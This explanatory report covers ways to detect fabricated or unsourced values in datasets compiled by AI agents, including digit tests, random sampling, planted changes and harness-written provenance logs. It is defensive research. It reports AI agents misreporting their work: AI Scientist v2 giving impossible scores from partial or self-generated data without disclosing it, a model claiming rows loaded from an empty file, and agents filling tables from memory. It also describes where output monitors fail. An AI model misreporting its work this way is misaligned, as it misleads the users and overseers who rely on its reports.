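What experts notice also depends on how the data are plotted. In *Looks Good To Me* (2019), Correll, Li and colleagues showed people 20 charts at a time. Nineteen showed ordinary random samples, and in the remaining one a fifth of the values were identical. People picked out the flawed chart 35% of the time when the data were drawn as smooth curves, and 85% of the time when they were drawn as faint dots, which pile up into a dark spot where values repeat. Guessing would have worked 5% of the time, so even the smooth curves gave some clue, but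 most people missed it.

A reviewer who sees only a finished paper may lack the information needed to spot fabricated data. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two AI research systems datasets with 20% or 30% of the test examples deliberately mislabelled. An honest method could therefore score at most about 80% or 70%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. The logs showed that it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. A reviewer who knew about the wrong labels would have rejected these scores, which would otherwise look like excellent results.

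Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for four other kinds of research fault, such as reporting only the best results. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. This does not measure how well human experts would do, but experts who read only the paper would lack the same information.

In 2012, in a case that did not involve AI, the British anaesthetist John Carlisle examined one researcher's clinical trials and compared the patients' characteristics at the start of treatment. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* recounts that the pattern was very unlikely to have come from proper random assignment, and that a later investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers. Journals had accepted those papers, presumably after experts had read many of them. A reader judging whether each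 number was reasonable would have missed the evidence, which was in the distribution of the numbers.

Expert reviewers are much more likely to catch fabricated data when they can examine the data behind a summary. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a nine-month period in which the journal *Anaesthesia* requested anonymised patient data and statistical code for every clinical trial it sent for review. A reviewer with those files can recalculate a result and look for repeated or impossible records. The economist's colleague would need the office's own data to check the chart in the same way.

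## Checking the values themselves

The economist can test her file without opening the trace if she has a few trustworthy figures to compare it with. The checks range from counting rows, which takes a minute, to looking up dozens of cells in the office's database, which may take an afternoon. They catch many invented numbers and incomplete downloads, but a file of accurately remembered rates can pass all of them. Detecting such a file requires tests designed to identify recall, and these also miss some cases.

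### Counts, gaps and known values

The easiest check is to count the rows and compare the total with the expected number. For example, annual rates for five countries over ten years should fill 50 rows. For a database query, the expected number has to come from the source, because the agent's own count may be wrong in the same way as its file. This check would have caught the half-read revenue table and the incomplete Ebola downloads described earlier, but it would not catch a wrong value inside a row.

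Where the source has gaps, checking them is more revealing. Suppose the office has no 2017 rate for one of the five countries because the survey changed that year. A real download would leave the cell empty or include a note. If the file has 8.3% there, the agent did not get that number from the office. It may have interpolated between 2016 and 2018 while cleaning the data, which is a milder fault, but the chart's source line would still be wrong.

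The economist could also compare a few cells with *anchor values*, figures she has looked up in the source herself. The rate for the largest country in a quiet year is a poor anchor, because a strong model can probably reproduce it from memory. Cells for the smallest country, the latest year or a year with a sudden jump are better choices. Checking three or four of these can reveal that the agent filled the table from a general impression. If they all match, she still knows little about the other 46, because she picked the cells by hand and cannot attach a probability to the result.

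### Totals and rates that have to agree

Some columns must fit together. The labour force is the number of employed people plus the number of unemployed people, and the unemployment rate is the unemployed as a percentage of the labour force. If a file gives one country 21.50 million employed, 1.42 million unemployed and a rate of 6.8%, the economist can recompute the rate:

1.42 / (21.50 + 1.42) = 1.42 / 22.92 ≈ 6.2%

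Rounding cannot explain the difference, because if the office rounds both counts to the nearest 10,000, the true rate must lie between about 6.17% and 6.22%. A model that recalls the three figures separately can get each of them nearly right, and together they can still fail to satisfy the identity.

A file that contains only rates allows a weaker test. The national rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, so it has to lie between them. It also has to lie between the lowest and highest regional rates.

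These tests miss a file in which the agent made up the counts and then calculated the rate from them, because the arithmetic will be correct. Real data can also fail, because offices sometimes take two columns from different surveys or seasonally adjust each column separately, and the parts then don't quite add up to the total. A failed identity is a good reason to look up the cells involved, but it isn't proof that anyone invented them.

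### Digits and rounding

Auditors sometimes look for fabrication in the digits. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, the first digit follows *Benford's law*, under which the digit *d* comes first with this probability:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

In many real datasets, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. A person who makes up figures may not know this and may spread the first digits too evenly.

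Language models may be harder to catch with a Benford test. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the digits in a large open training corpus closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and this bias was even stronger in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers. The models are old and mostly small, and they were doing arithmetic rather than inventing datasets, so the result only hints that invented tables would pass a Benford test, though it does weaken the case for relying on one.

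Benford's law doesn't suit the economist's file anyway, because national unemployment rates mostly fall in a narrow range and their first digits depend on that range.

Checking last digits is a little more promising. Among fifty rates given to one decimal place, each final digit should appear about five times, and any count from one to nine would be unremarkable. Only an extreme pattern, such as twenty rates ending in 5, would stand out. The test is more sensitive with larger files, but a model trained on many real tables may have learned to vary the last digit too.

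Changes in rounding can be informative even in a small file. If the office publishes every rate to one decimal place but the file has whole numbers for the first four years, those years may have come from somewhere else. The economist should first check whether the spreadsheet program is displaying 8.0 as 8.

### Means that whole numbers cannot produce

Agents also compile tables of results from published studies, and these often contain averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Brown and Heathers (2016) showed in *The GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means) that many such averages are arithmetically impossible.

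Suppose an agent reports that 28 people gave an average answer of 3.47. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too. The test goes as follows:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 3.47 × 28 = 97.16.
2. Round to the nearest whole number, which is 97.
3. Divide again: 97 / 28 = 3.464, which rounds to 3.46.

The next possible total, 98, gives 3.50. No set of 28 whole numbers has a mean that rounds to 3.47, so the reported mean, the number of people or the description of the scale must be wrong.

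With 28 people, a mean can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, so an ending chosen at random would fail 72% of the time. The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 75 people, a random ending fails only 25% of the time, although six random means would all pass only 17.8% of the time (0.75⁶). With 100 people or more, every two-digit ending is possible.

If each person's score is an average of several questions, the checker has to multiply the number of people by the number of questions. Twenty-five people who answered five questions each count as 125, which is too many to test. Percentages with one decimal place can be tested in groups of up to about 1,000, because they are fractions with three decimals. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, since 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

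A related test, GRIMMER, checks the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to software that runs both tests, explains that the mean must pass GRIM and that some set of whole numbers with a permitted total must produce the reported standard deviation. For example, if ten whole numbers have a mean of 3.5 and a reported standard deviation of 1.20, their squares would have to add up to about 135.5, but the squares of whole numbers add up to a whole number. The nearest whole-number sums give standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.22, so 1.20 is impossible.

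A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the cause is often innocent. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test with GRIM. They obtained data or technical details for nine of the more serious cases and confirmed a reporting error in each. The causes included misreported sample sizes, missing answers and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. An agent that accurately copied one of these means would also fail the test.

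A correct mean that an agent remembered from a famous article would pass the GRIM test. GRIM also can't check the economist's file, because statistics offices estimate unemployment rates by weighting survey answers, and a weighted average can end in any decimal digits.

### Comparing a random sample with the source

The most dependable general check is to draw cells at random and look each one up. If a share *p* of the cells is wrong, one draw misses the wrong cells with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

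1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the cells are wrong, 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives the number of draws needed for the same chance at other error rates.

| Share of cells that are wrong | Cells to check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the file hardly matters once it is large, so a sample of 59 cells works as well for fifty thousand cells as for five thousand. A small file needs a smaller sample, because the checker doesn't draw the same cell twice. If 5 of the economist's 50 rates are wrong, checking 22 is enough, rather than the 29 given in the table. With so few cells, though, she might as well compare all of them.

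The draws have to be random. An agent that lost its connection halfway through might fill the bottom of a table from memory, and someone who checks only the first twenty rows would see only real data. Random draws can catch fabricated values anywhere in the table. If a single bad country or month would ruin the analysis, it is sensible to add at least one draw from each country or month.

A sample without errors does not prove that the whole file is correct. If 1% of the cells are wrong, a random sample of 59 has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The checker should also decide in advance what counts as a match, including how many decimals must agree and which vintage of the data to use, because it is tempting to excuse a small difference after seeing it.

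*p* is the share of cells that are wrong, which can be much smaller than the share that are fabricated. Suppose an agent typed an entire table from memory and got 95% of it right. Every value is fabricated, but the sample would probably turn up only a few mismatches, which could pass for typing errors. So even one unexplained mismatch is a reason to find out how the agent obtained the whole file, not just to correct that cell.

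### A whale-stranding dataset

Endacott's whale-stranding case shows what these checks can and cannot establish. Some researchers suspect that whales navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, so a stranding dataset may record the field strength at each site. Endacott's data gave a field strength of about 52,586 nanotesla, when the correct figure was about 56,270, and the coordinates were off by about 100 km. A later audit examined the data.

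The two figures differ by 3,684 nT, or about 6.5%. A range check would not have caught the error, because the magnetic field at the Earth's surface runs from roughly 25,000 to 65,000 nT and both figures are well within that range. An anchor value from a public model of the field, which gives the expected strength for any place and date, would have exposed the error quickly.

The wrong coordinates probably don't explain the wrong field strength. The field strengthens by around 40,000 nT over the 10,000 km from the weakest regions near the equator to the strongest near the poles, an average of 4 nT per kilometre. A position error of 100 km would therefore typically shift the field by several hundred nanotesla, but the field strength is off by 3,684 nT.

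The case also includes a claimed contradiction in the gradient, the rate at which the field changes with distance, but this is weaker evidence. A difference of 305.3 nT is 30.5 nT per kilometre over 10 km and 20.35 nT per kilometre over 15 km. The two gradients conflict only if they describe the same distance, so the arithmetic alone does not show that anyone made them up. Either gradient would be steep for the Earth's main field, but magnetic rocks can produce changes like this locally.

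The cause was partly a faulty scrape, in which a program copied data from web pages incorrectly. Those errors are not fabrication in the sense used here. The value checks show that the numbers were wrong, but they could not have distinguished scraping errors from values an agent had filled in from memory. Someone who concluded from these checks that an agent had invented everything would have left the scraper broken.

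### Whether accuracy drops after the training cutoff

A model recalls values less accurately near its training cutoff and has to forecast later ones. A checker can therefore compare the file with the source on both sides of the cutoff and look for a jump in the errors, which a real download should not show.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older model whose training data ended in October 2023, by asking whether US GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5% and telling it to ignore everything after 2010. For quarters after 2010 but before its real cutoff, the model was right 98.0% of the time, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% figure can cover only about eight quarters, but the drop is consistent with other evidence. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026)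 found that ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of US inflation were largely inaccurate and out of date, although its "forecasts" of past periods had looked as good as those from standard methods.

The best cells to check are those whose true values were surprising. In an experiment by Crane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5's forecasts missed both the weak GDP growth and the strong industrial production of early 2025. A file that contains a surprising value like these probably came from a source.

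Accuracy after the cutoff is less convincing when the series is easy to guess. If unemployment was 5.2% last month, repeating 5.2% will usually be close. Even for GDP, a model can do better than chance without knowing the outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether growth was above 2%. Some of the models were trained solely on text from before a fixed date, so they could not have known most of the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models scored up to about 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with strong growth. A fair test therefore compares accuracy with that of a forecast that uses no memory of the outcome, such as repeating the last value before the cutoff.

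The cutoff can be uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training corpus of one open model, OLMo-2, for statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The latest text they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the developer's stated cutoff. It is safer to leave out the year before the official date than to treat that date as exact.

For current models, there may also be very little data from after the knowledge cutoff. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict household economic behaviour, gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. In December 2026, that leaves about five months of new releases. A monthly price series would provide a few test values, but the economist's annual rates would provide none, since statistical offices have not yet published a rate for the whole of 2026. Checking only post-cutoff values also misses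 an agent that downloaded the latest figures but filled in the older ones from memory.

### Whether the file mixes vintages

The checker can compare each value with both the first release and the current figure, because a downloaded column should normally match a single vintage throughout, while one filled from memory can mix several. This constructed example uses quarterly GDP growth, in per cent.

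| Quarter | First release | Current figure | Agent's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first value matches only the first release, the second matches only the current figure, and the third matches neither. The fourth doesn't help because the office never revised it. Downloading either column would not produce this pattern, but the checker should also look at the releases in between, because 2.8 could be a second estimate. The Philadelphia Fed archives past vintages of major US series.

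It is especially useful to check for outdated first releases. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled the first release of GDP growth for the 2010s with a typical error of 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.07 for the revised figure. They suggest this may be because online news mostly reports first releases. A file filled from memory could therefore contain figures that were correct when they were reported but have since been revised.

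A revision published after the training cutoff gives a cleaner test, which also works for old years. Suppose the office revised the whole ten-year series in October 2026. A file downloaded in December would contain the new rates throughout, and a model whose training ended in June could not have learned them. If the agent's file has the new figures in many cells, the agent almost certainly got them during the run, though not necessarily from the office. If it has the old figures, the agent may have recalled them or found an outdated copy online.

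Vintage tests fail for series that statistical offices rarely revise. National unemployment rates change little between vintages, so most of the economist's fifty cells might match more than one. The tests can also raise false alarms, since an analyst may deliberately join an old file to a new one.

### Planting a change in a copy of the source

None of these checks work when the agent remembers the published figures accurately. To test for this case, the economist, or a colleague who runs the office's servers, could copy the table to a test address, change a few rates so that they differ from the published ones, and give the agent the same request. If the copy lists Spain's 2019 rate as 13.6% when the published rate is 14.1%, an agent that reports 13.6% must have read the copy. An agent that reports 14.1% did not report what the source contained, even though its figure is correct for Spain.

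The change has to be larger than rounding or an ordinary revision, but not so large that the agent mistakes it for a typo. The test files also need clear labels, so that nobody later uses the altered rates as data.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, applied this idea to agents that analyse biological data. Their main test used 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one version of the files that preserved the evidence for the answer, one that removed it and one that reversed it. They checked every edit by calculating a statistic, chosen in advance, that showed what an agent using the data should conclude.

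Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to missing evidence and changed its conclusion when the evidence was reversed, the score fell to 41%. This 54-point gap does not measure memory alone, because agents could also reach right answers in other ways, such as ruling out the other options in a multiple-choice question.

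In one run, PECAM1, the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, had been deleted from the file. The agent noticed that it was missing and still chose it, calling it "the only option left". The benchmark marked this as fully correct. The models that misdescribed altered charts in the *bluffbench* test made a similar mistake, but this agent had noticed and reported the missing gene before it answered.

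Zhang and Li found better evidence for the role of memory when they hid the gene names on ten questions. Agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could evidently read the data but were less likely to act on it when they saw familiar names. The economist could make a similar comparison by replacing the country names in the test copy with codes. If the agent correctly returns the altered rates for "Country A" but reports the published rates for Spain, memory is the likely cause.

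Testers can easily reveal a planted change by accident. While developing their test, Zhang and Li found that an agent had worked out one swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so they rewrote every version of the data, including the original, in the same way. A test copy of the office's table would need the same care with notes, totals and dates. If the altered rate no longer agrees with the number of unemployed people in the next column, the agent may reasonably suspect an error.

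An agent that returns the published rate may have skipped the download, or it may have fetched the altered rate and silently "corrected" it. These are different faults, and only the trace shows which one occurred. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of 542 factual questions, gives models either a correct or an incorrect tool result and compares their answers with what they would have said from memory, because a model that always trusts its tools would also repeat their mistakes. The ideal response to the planted 13.6% is to report it as the source's figure and mention that it looks inconsistent with the published rate.

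If the agent analyses a file that the user supplies, a simpler version of the check needs no test server. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of a dataset separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and asked GPT-5.2-Codex the same yes-or-no question about the real and the shuffled data. They used 11 datasets, with 100 runs of each kind. For five datasets, the agent clearly said yes to the real data and answered differently when the data were shuffled. For another, *caschools*, it leaned towards yes on the real data, but its answers overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data to pass the check. The other five gave no support for a yes. This method tests whether a conclusion depends on the data, so it would not reveal that an agent had typed in the values beforehand.

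Of these checks, only the planted change can detect values filled in from memory when the memory is accurate and the series has never been revised. But it tests only new runs of the agent. Gurram's repeated runs suggested that the same agent can download data on one attempt and skip the download on the next, and it may also behave differently if it recognises the test address. Ten runs that all return the altered rates would give the economist a good reason to trust the agent more in future, but they would not show where the fifty numbers in her original file came from.

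## Tracing each value to a logged retrieval

To learn where the fifty numbers came from, the economist needs a record of the run that produced them. If the harness kept a provenance log, a program can compare every number in her file with the data the agent received and list any that don't match. This check exposes values the agent filled in from memory, even when they are correct. It works less well when the agent received real data but lost part of it or mislabeled it.

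### What the log should contain

A usable log has an entry for every retrieval. In this constructed entry, the statistics office's server sent only part of the data.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Address or query | Annual unemployment rate, total, Spain, 2016–2025 | Whether the agent asked the right source for the right series |
| Time | 5 December 2026, 10:42 UTC | Which vintage the office was publishing |
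| Status | Success | Whether the server reported an error |
| Bytes received | 412 | Whether the reply was empty or unusually small |
| Rows received | 6 | How much data arrived |
| Rows expected | 10 | Whether anything is missing |
| File hash | 9f3c…e1 | Whether anyone has changed the saved reply |
| Code version | Script version 3 | How the agent turned the reply into a table |

The harness should also save the raw reply, because the audit consists mostly of searching it. The hash in the log is a short code calculated from the reply's contents, so if anyone changes a single digit in the saved copy, the copy's hash will no longer match the logged one.

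The expected row count is easy to leave out, but here it is the only field that clearly shows the problem. The server reported success, and few people would notice that 412 bytes is too small. The expected count has to come from the request or the office, not from the reply.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, also recommends logging the later steps that used each result. For a dataset, the code version covers much of this, since an auditor can read the script to see how the reply became a table.

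The log must also record the request that ran, which can differ from the one the model wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among commands that contained code, long text or escape sequences (character codes that start with a backslash), the tool altered 12.0% before running them. When it altered the backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message in 80.7% of cases. Judgments based on the agents' traces attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the software between the model and the program had caused more than half. An auditor who has only the model's version of a query could also wrongly blame the model.

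### Why the harness has to write the log

An agent can fabricate a log entry as easily as a table. The Claude model that reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty file had in effect written a false log entry. A log that the agent keeps itself is therefore no better evidence than its closing message. The harness has to write the entries and store them where the agent can't edit them.

*Tool receipts* make such a log harder to forge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness writes a receipt for each tool call it executes. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few important facts from the output. The harness signs it with a code calculated from these contents and a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never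 ran.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu planted the errors by editing correct answers, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", so the rates may differ for mistakes that agents make themselves.

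When the harness has no access to an agent's tool calls, Basu's system downloads every web page the agent cites and compares it with the agent's claims. This check caught 78.4% of invented addresses. But finding the right figure on a real page does not show that the agent visited it.

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate a receipt's signature, but the signature formula as printed doesn't include that number. In a log for datasets, the signature should explicitly cover the row counts.

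Anyone who can check Basu's signatures can also forge them, because both tasks use the same key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) avoids this with public-key signatures, which a reader can verify without being able to create them. Maxwell's program relays the agent's tool calls from a separate process, which keeps the signing key out of the agent's process. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. The program also distinguishes completed calls from those that the server rejected before running, those that ran and failed, and those that a crash interrupted. Only a completed call can support a claim that the agent downloaded something.

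If the economist runs the harness on her own computer and nobody else needs to trust the log, signatures add little to a plain file that the agent can't access. They are more useful when she sends the log to a journal or a colleague.

Maxwell points out that the program cannot detect a server that reports success but returns false data, and that it misses any tool the agent can use without going through the program. The economist's agent had such a tool, because it could run Python code with internet access. A signed receipt would prove that the script ran, but not that it contacted the office. To record whether it did, the harness would have to route the script's internet traffic through a proxy that logs each request, or block the traffic and offer a logged download tool instead.

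### Matching the values to the log

Once the log exists, an auditor or a program can check a file in six steps:

1. Extract every value from the file with its label, including the place, series, period and unit.
2. Collect the raw replies from the logged retrievals. Leave out anything that the agent's own scripts printed, since a script can print numbers that the agent typed in.
3. Search the replies for each value, allowing for rounding, and accept a match only if the labels agree.
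4. If a value has no match, check whether it is a total, mean or other calculation, and recompute it from the replies.
5. For every reply used, compare the rows received with the rows expected.
6. Flag everything that fails a step, and record which step it failed.

To allow for rounding, the program can accept any difference of up to half a unit in the last digit. A reported 14.1 then matches any logged value from 14.05 to 14.15.

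Suppose the economist repeats her request on a smaller scale, with logging switched on. The log of this constructed run has four entries.

| Entry | Request | Rows received | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spain, total, 2017–2019 | 3 of 3 | 17.2, 15.3, 14.1 |
| B | Portugal, men, 2017–2019 | 3 of 3 | 8.6, 6.7, 5.9 |
| C | Italy, total, 2017–2019 | 2 of 3 | 11.2, 10.6 |
| D | Greece, total, 2017–2019 | 0 of 3, timed out | None |

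The agent's file contains five values.

| Value in the file | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, total, 2019: 14.1 | The same value and label in entry A | Traced |
| Spain, mean for 2017–2019: 15.5 | (17.2 + 15.3 + 14.1) / 3 ≈ 15.53 | Traced by calculation |
| Portugal, total, 2019: 5.9 | The same value in entry B, but for men | Flagged, wrong series |
| Italy, mean for 2017–2019: 10.9 | (11.2 + 10.6) / 2 = 10.9, with one year missing | Flagged, incomplete |
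| Greece, total, 2019: 17.3 | Nothing | Flagged, no source |

A program that searched only for numbers would have accepted the Portuguese rate, and one that ignored row counts would have accepted the Italian mean. The flagged values also need different repairs. The agent has to correct its query for Portugal and repeat its request for Italy. It has no data from the office for Greece.

### A monitor that sends answers back

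Kaynar and colleagues built a simpler version of this check into their experiment with deliberately failing tools. Their Monitor, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, starts advising an agent once an error message appears. When the agent submits a final answer, the Monitor checks it in up to four stages:

1. *Grounding.* A program picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
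2. *Surface.* If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recomputation.* If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. This happens before a grounding rejection, so that the program does not mistake a correct total for an invented number.
4. *Drift.* The model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

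After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. The table gives the results as percentages of runs.

| Outcome | No Monitor | Without the drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Wrong answer stated as fact, partial data only | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

The Monitor helped overall, especially with the two Llama models, whose right answers rose by about 20 points each. Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong answers fell by 6.9 points, but its right answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recomputation stage sometimes rejected correct results because it misinterpreted the task, for example when the answer was a total converted to another unit.

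Partial data remained the main weakness. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted, because a truncated reply triggers no error message. The final checks also helped little, because a correct sum of half a table passes both grounding and recomputation. A check on the expected number of rows could have caught some of these cases, but none of the four stages includes one.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from tracing values. The Monitor advised agents during the run and checked their answers at the end, and Kaynar and colleagues don't report results for the final check alone.

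### A monitor that withholds answers

Gurram tested a monitor that uses much less computation. It calls no model and takes about seven millionths of a second per run. It withholds the agent's answer after the second tool or input error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. It also logs words that express uncertainty but does not act on them.

On 600 tasks, the monitor withheld about a third of GPT-4o-mini's answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as judged by text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding a third of the answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so the monitor's choices accounted for only about 4 of the 23 points.

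Even that advantage disappeared when Gurram used the validator, which compares answers with the correct tool output. The validator could score 475 tasks, of which the monitor had withheld 186. In a separate run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of those 186 wrong. It got 70% of all 475 tasks wrong, so 186 tasks chosen at random should have included about 130 wrong answers. The monitor therefore did no better than chance at picking out wrong answers, and possibly worse. Some of the shortfall may come from comparing separate runs, since GPT-4o-mini's results differed on about 15% of tasks even when Gurram repeated a run with identical settings.

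The rule about unmatched numbers did especially badly. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong as judged by text matching, compared with 56% of all answers. One reason is that it treated list numbering and parts of dates as data. An answer that began with "1." could fail because no tool had returned a 1.

The monitor also missed answers from runs without a tool call, because it had no tool output to compare them with. When a dataset is supposed to come from a named source, a monitor should flag every value if the log contains no retrieval.

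Several differences help explain why Kaynar and colleagues got better results. Their program checked only an answer's main values and could recalculate totals, so it probably raised fewer false alarms. False alarms also did less damage, because the agent could defend or correct its answer, whereas Gurram's monitor withheld the answer. Kaynar's agents also got advice from a stronger model.

The two monitors were also tested differently. Kaynar and colleagues compared theirs with no monitor, not with one that rejected answers at random and let the agent try again. Some of the improvement may therefore have come simply from the second attempt.

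### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Both monitors accept a number that appears anywhere in the tool outputs, which is a weak test when the log is large. Suppose a log holds 300 unemployment rates, spread evenly over the 171 possible values from 3.0 to 20.0. The chance that an invented rate in this range matches at least one of them is:

1 − (170/171)³⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar result in real files. They studied a benchmark in which nine research agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, producing 135 submissions. Only 21 passed the benchmark's integrity review. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files.

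Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the hand-labelled sample, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only match in the files was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Another credited its own method with a score that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. The other six numbers were not in the files, but the researchers could not show that the agents had invented them. Some were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like the results of calculations that the agents had never saved.

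A simple search accepts nearly all of these misplaced values, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the result file:

score = shared words / √(words in either place × words around the number in the paper)

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby wrong values such as 0.4573 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies a number only if the number scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy.

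In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a file entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker rejected it. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

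On papers held out for testing, the checker's precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.34. This means that 95% of the numbers it certified came from the right result, but it certified only about a third of all the numbers that came from the right result. These figures are weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers. The unweighted counts are small, with 27 of 29 certified numbers correct in the test papers and 78 of 85 in the whole sample.

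The same settings would be too lenient for the economist. The label "Portugal, unemployment, total, 2019" shares three of its four words with "Portugal, unemployment, men, 2019", and the two labels contain five distinct words between them. The score would be 3 / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67, far above the threshold, so the checker would accept the men's rate as the total. A low threshold makes sense for research agents because they label their files so inconsistently, but official tables have fixed labels, so a program can require an exact match.

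Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 identified more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also approved more unsupported ones. It identified 97% of the traceable numbers in the comparison sample. In the full sample, it approved 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker approved 7. When both approved a number in the comparison sample, that number was traceable in 51 of 52 cases.

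In the 99 papers it could process, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents, including Claude Opus 5.5. The Astra figure comes from only four papers, and the agents ran in different harnesses. Simply searching the agents' files for each value would have missed the difference between agents, since 99% of the values in Opus 5.5's papers appeared somewhere in its files.

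### Research agents that keep better records

An auditor can trace values only if the record is available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values for random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

*YouRA*, a research agent, records each hypothesis, its test results and the location of the supporting evidence in a shared file. Another part of the system checks for mock data and hard-coded results, and sends the work back for repair if it finds any. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) compared YouRA with two other systems on ten machine-learning tasks, using three Claude models from 2025 and early 2026. Two AI analysers then inspected the code and result files behind each paper and classified its data as real, synthetic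 or fabricated. Both found real data behind 27 of YouRA's 30 papers, compared with 17 of 30 for AI Scientist V2 and 11 of 30 for MLR-Agent.

This is limited evidence against fabrication, because almost all the other papers used synthetic data and the analysers labelled only one of the 90 papers fabricated. YouRA also had more tools for finding data than the other systems. Woo and colleagues tested versions without the shared file, and their papers scored lower on quality, but they don't report whether those versions used less real data. In a separate count, YouRA's papers had less false or unsupported content than MLR-Agent's and about as much as AI Scientist V2's.

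In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a good record helps an auditor. Their system saves every query, report and version of the code in an organised tree. They took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditing agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the false claims. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the final report. Calling all 50 claims false would have scored 0.667, so the agent evidently missed most of the false claims when it had only the report.

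The same auditor did less well with the records of two other research agents, even though the records contained the evidence. One report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value. The other report left out a warning about how the agent had chosen its model, and all three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered over several experiments. A provenance log should therefore link each value directly to its retrieval, so that an auditor does not have to search thousands of lines for it.

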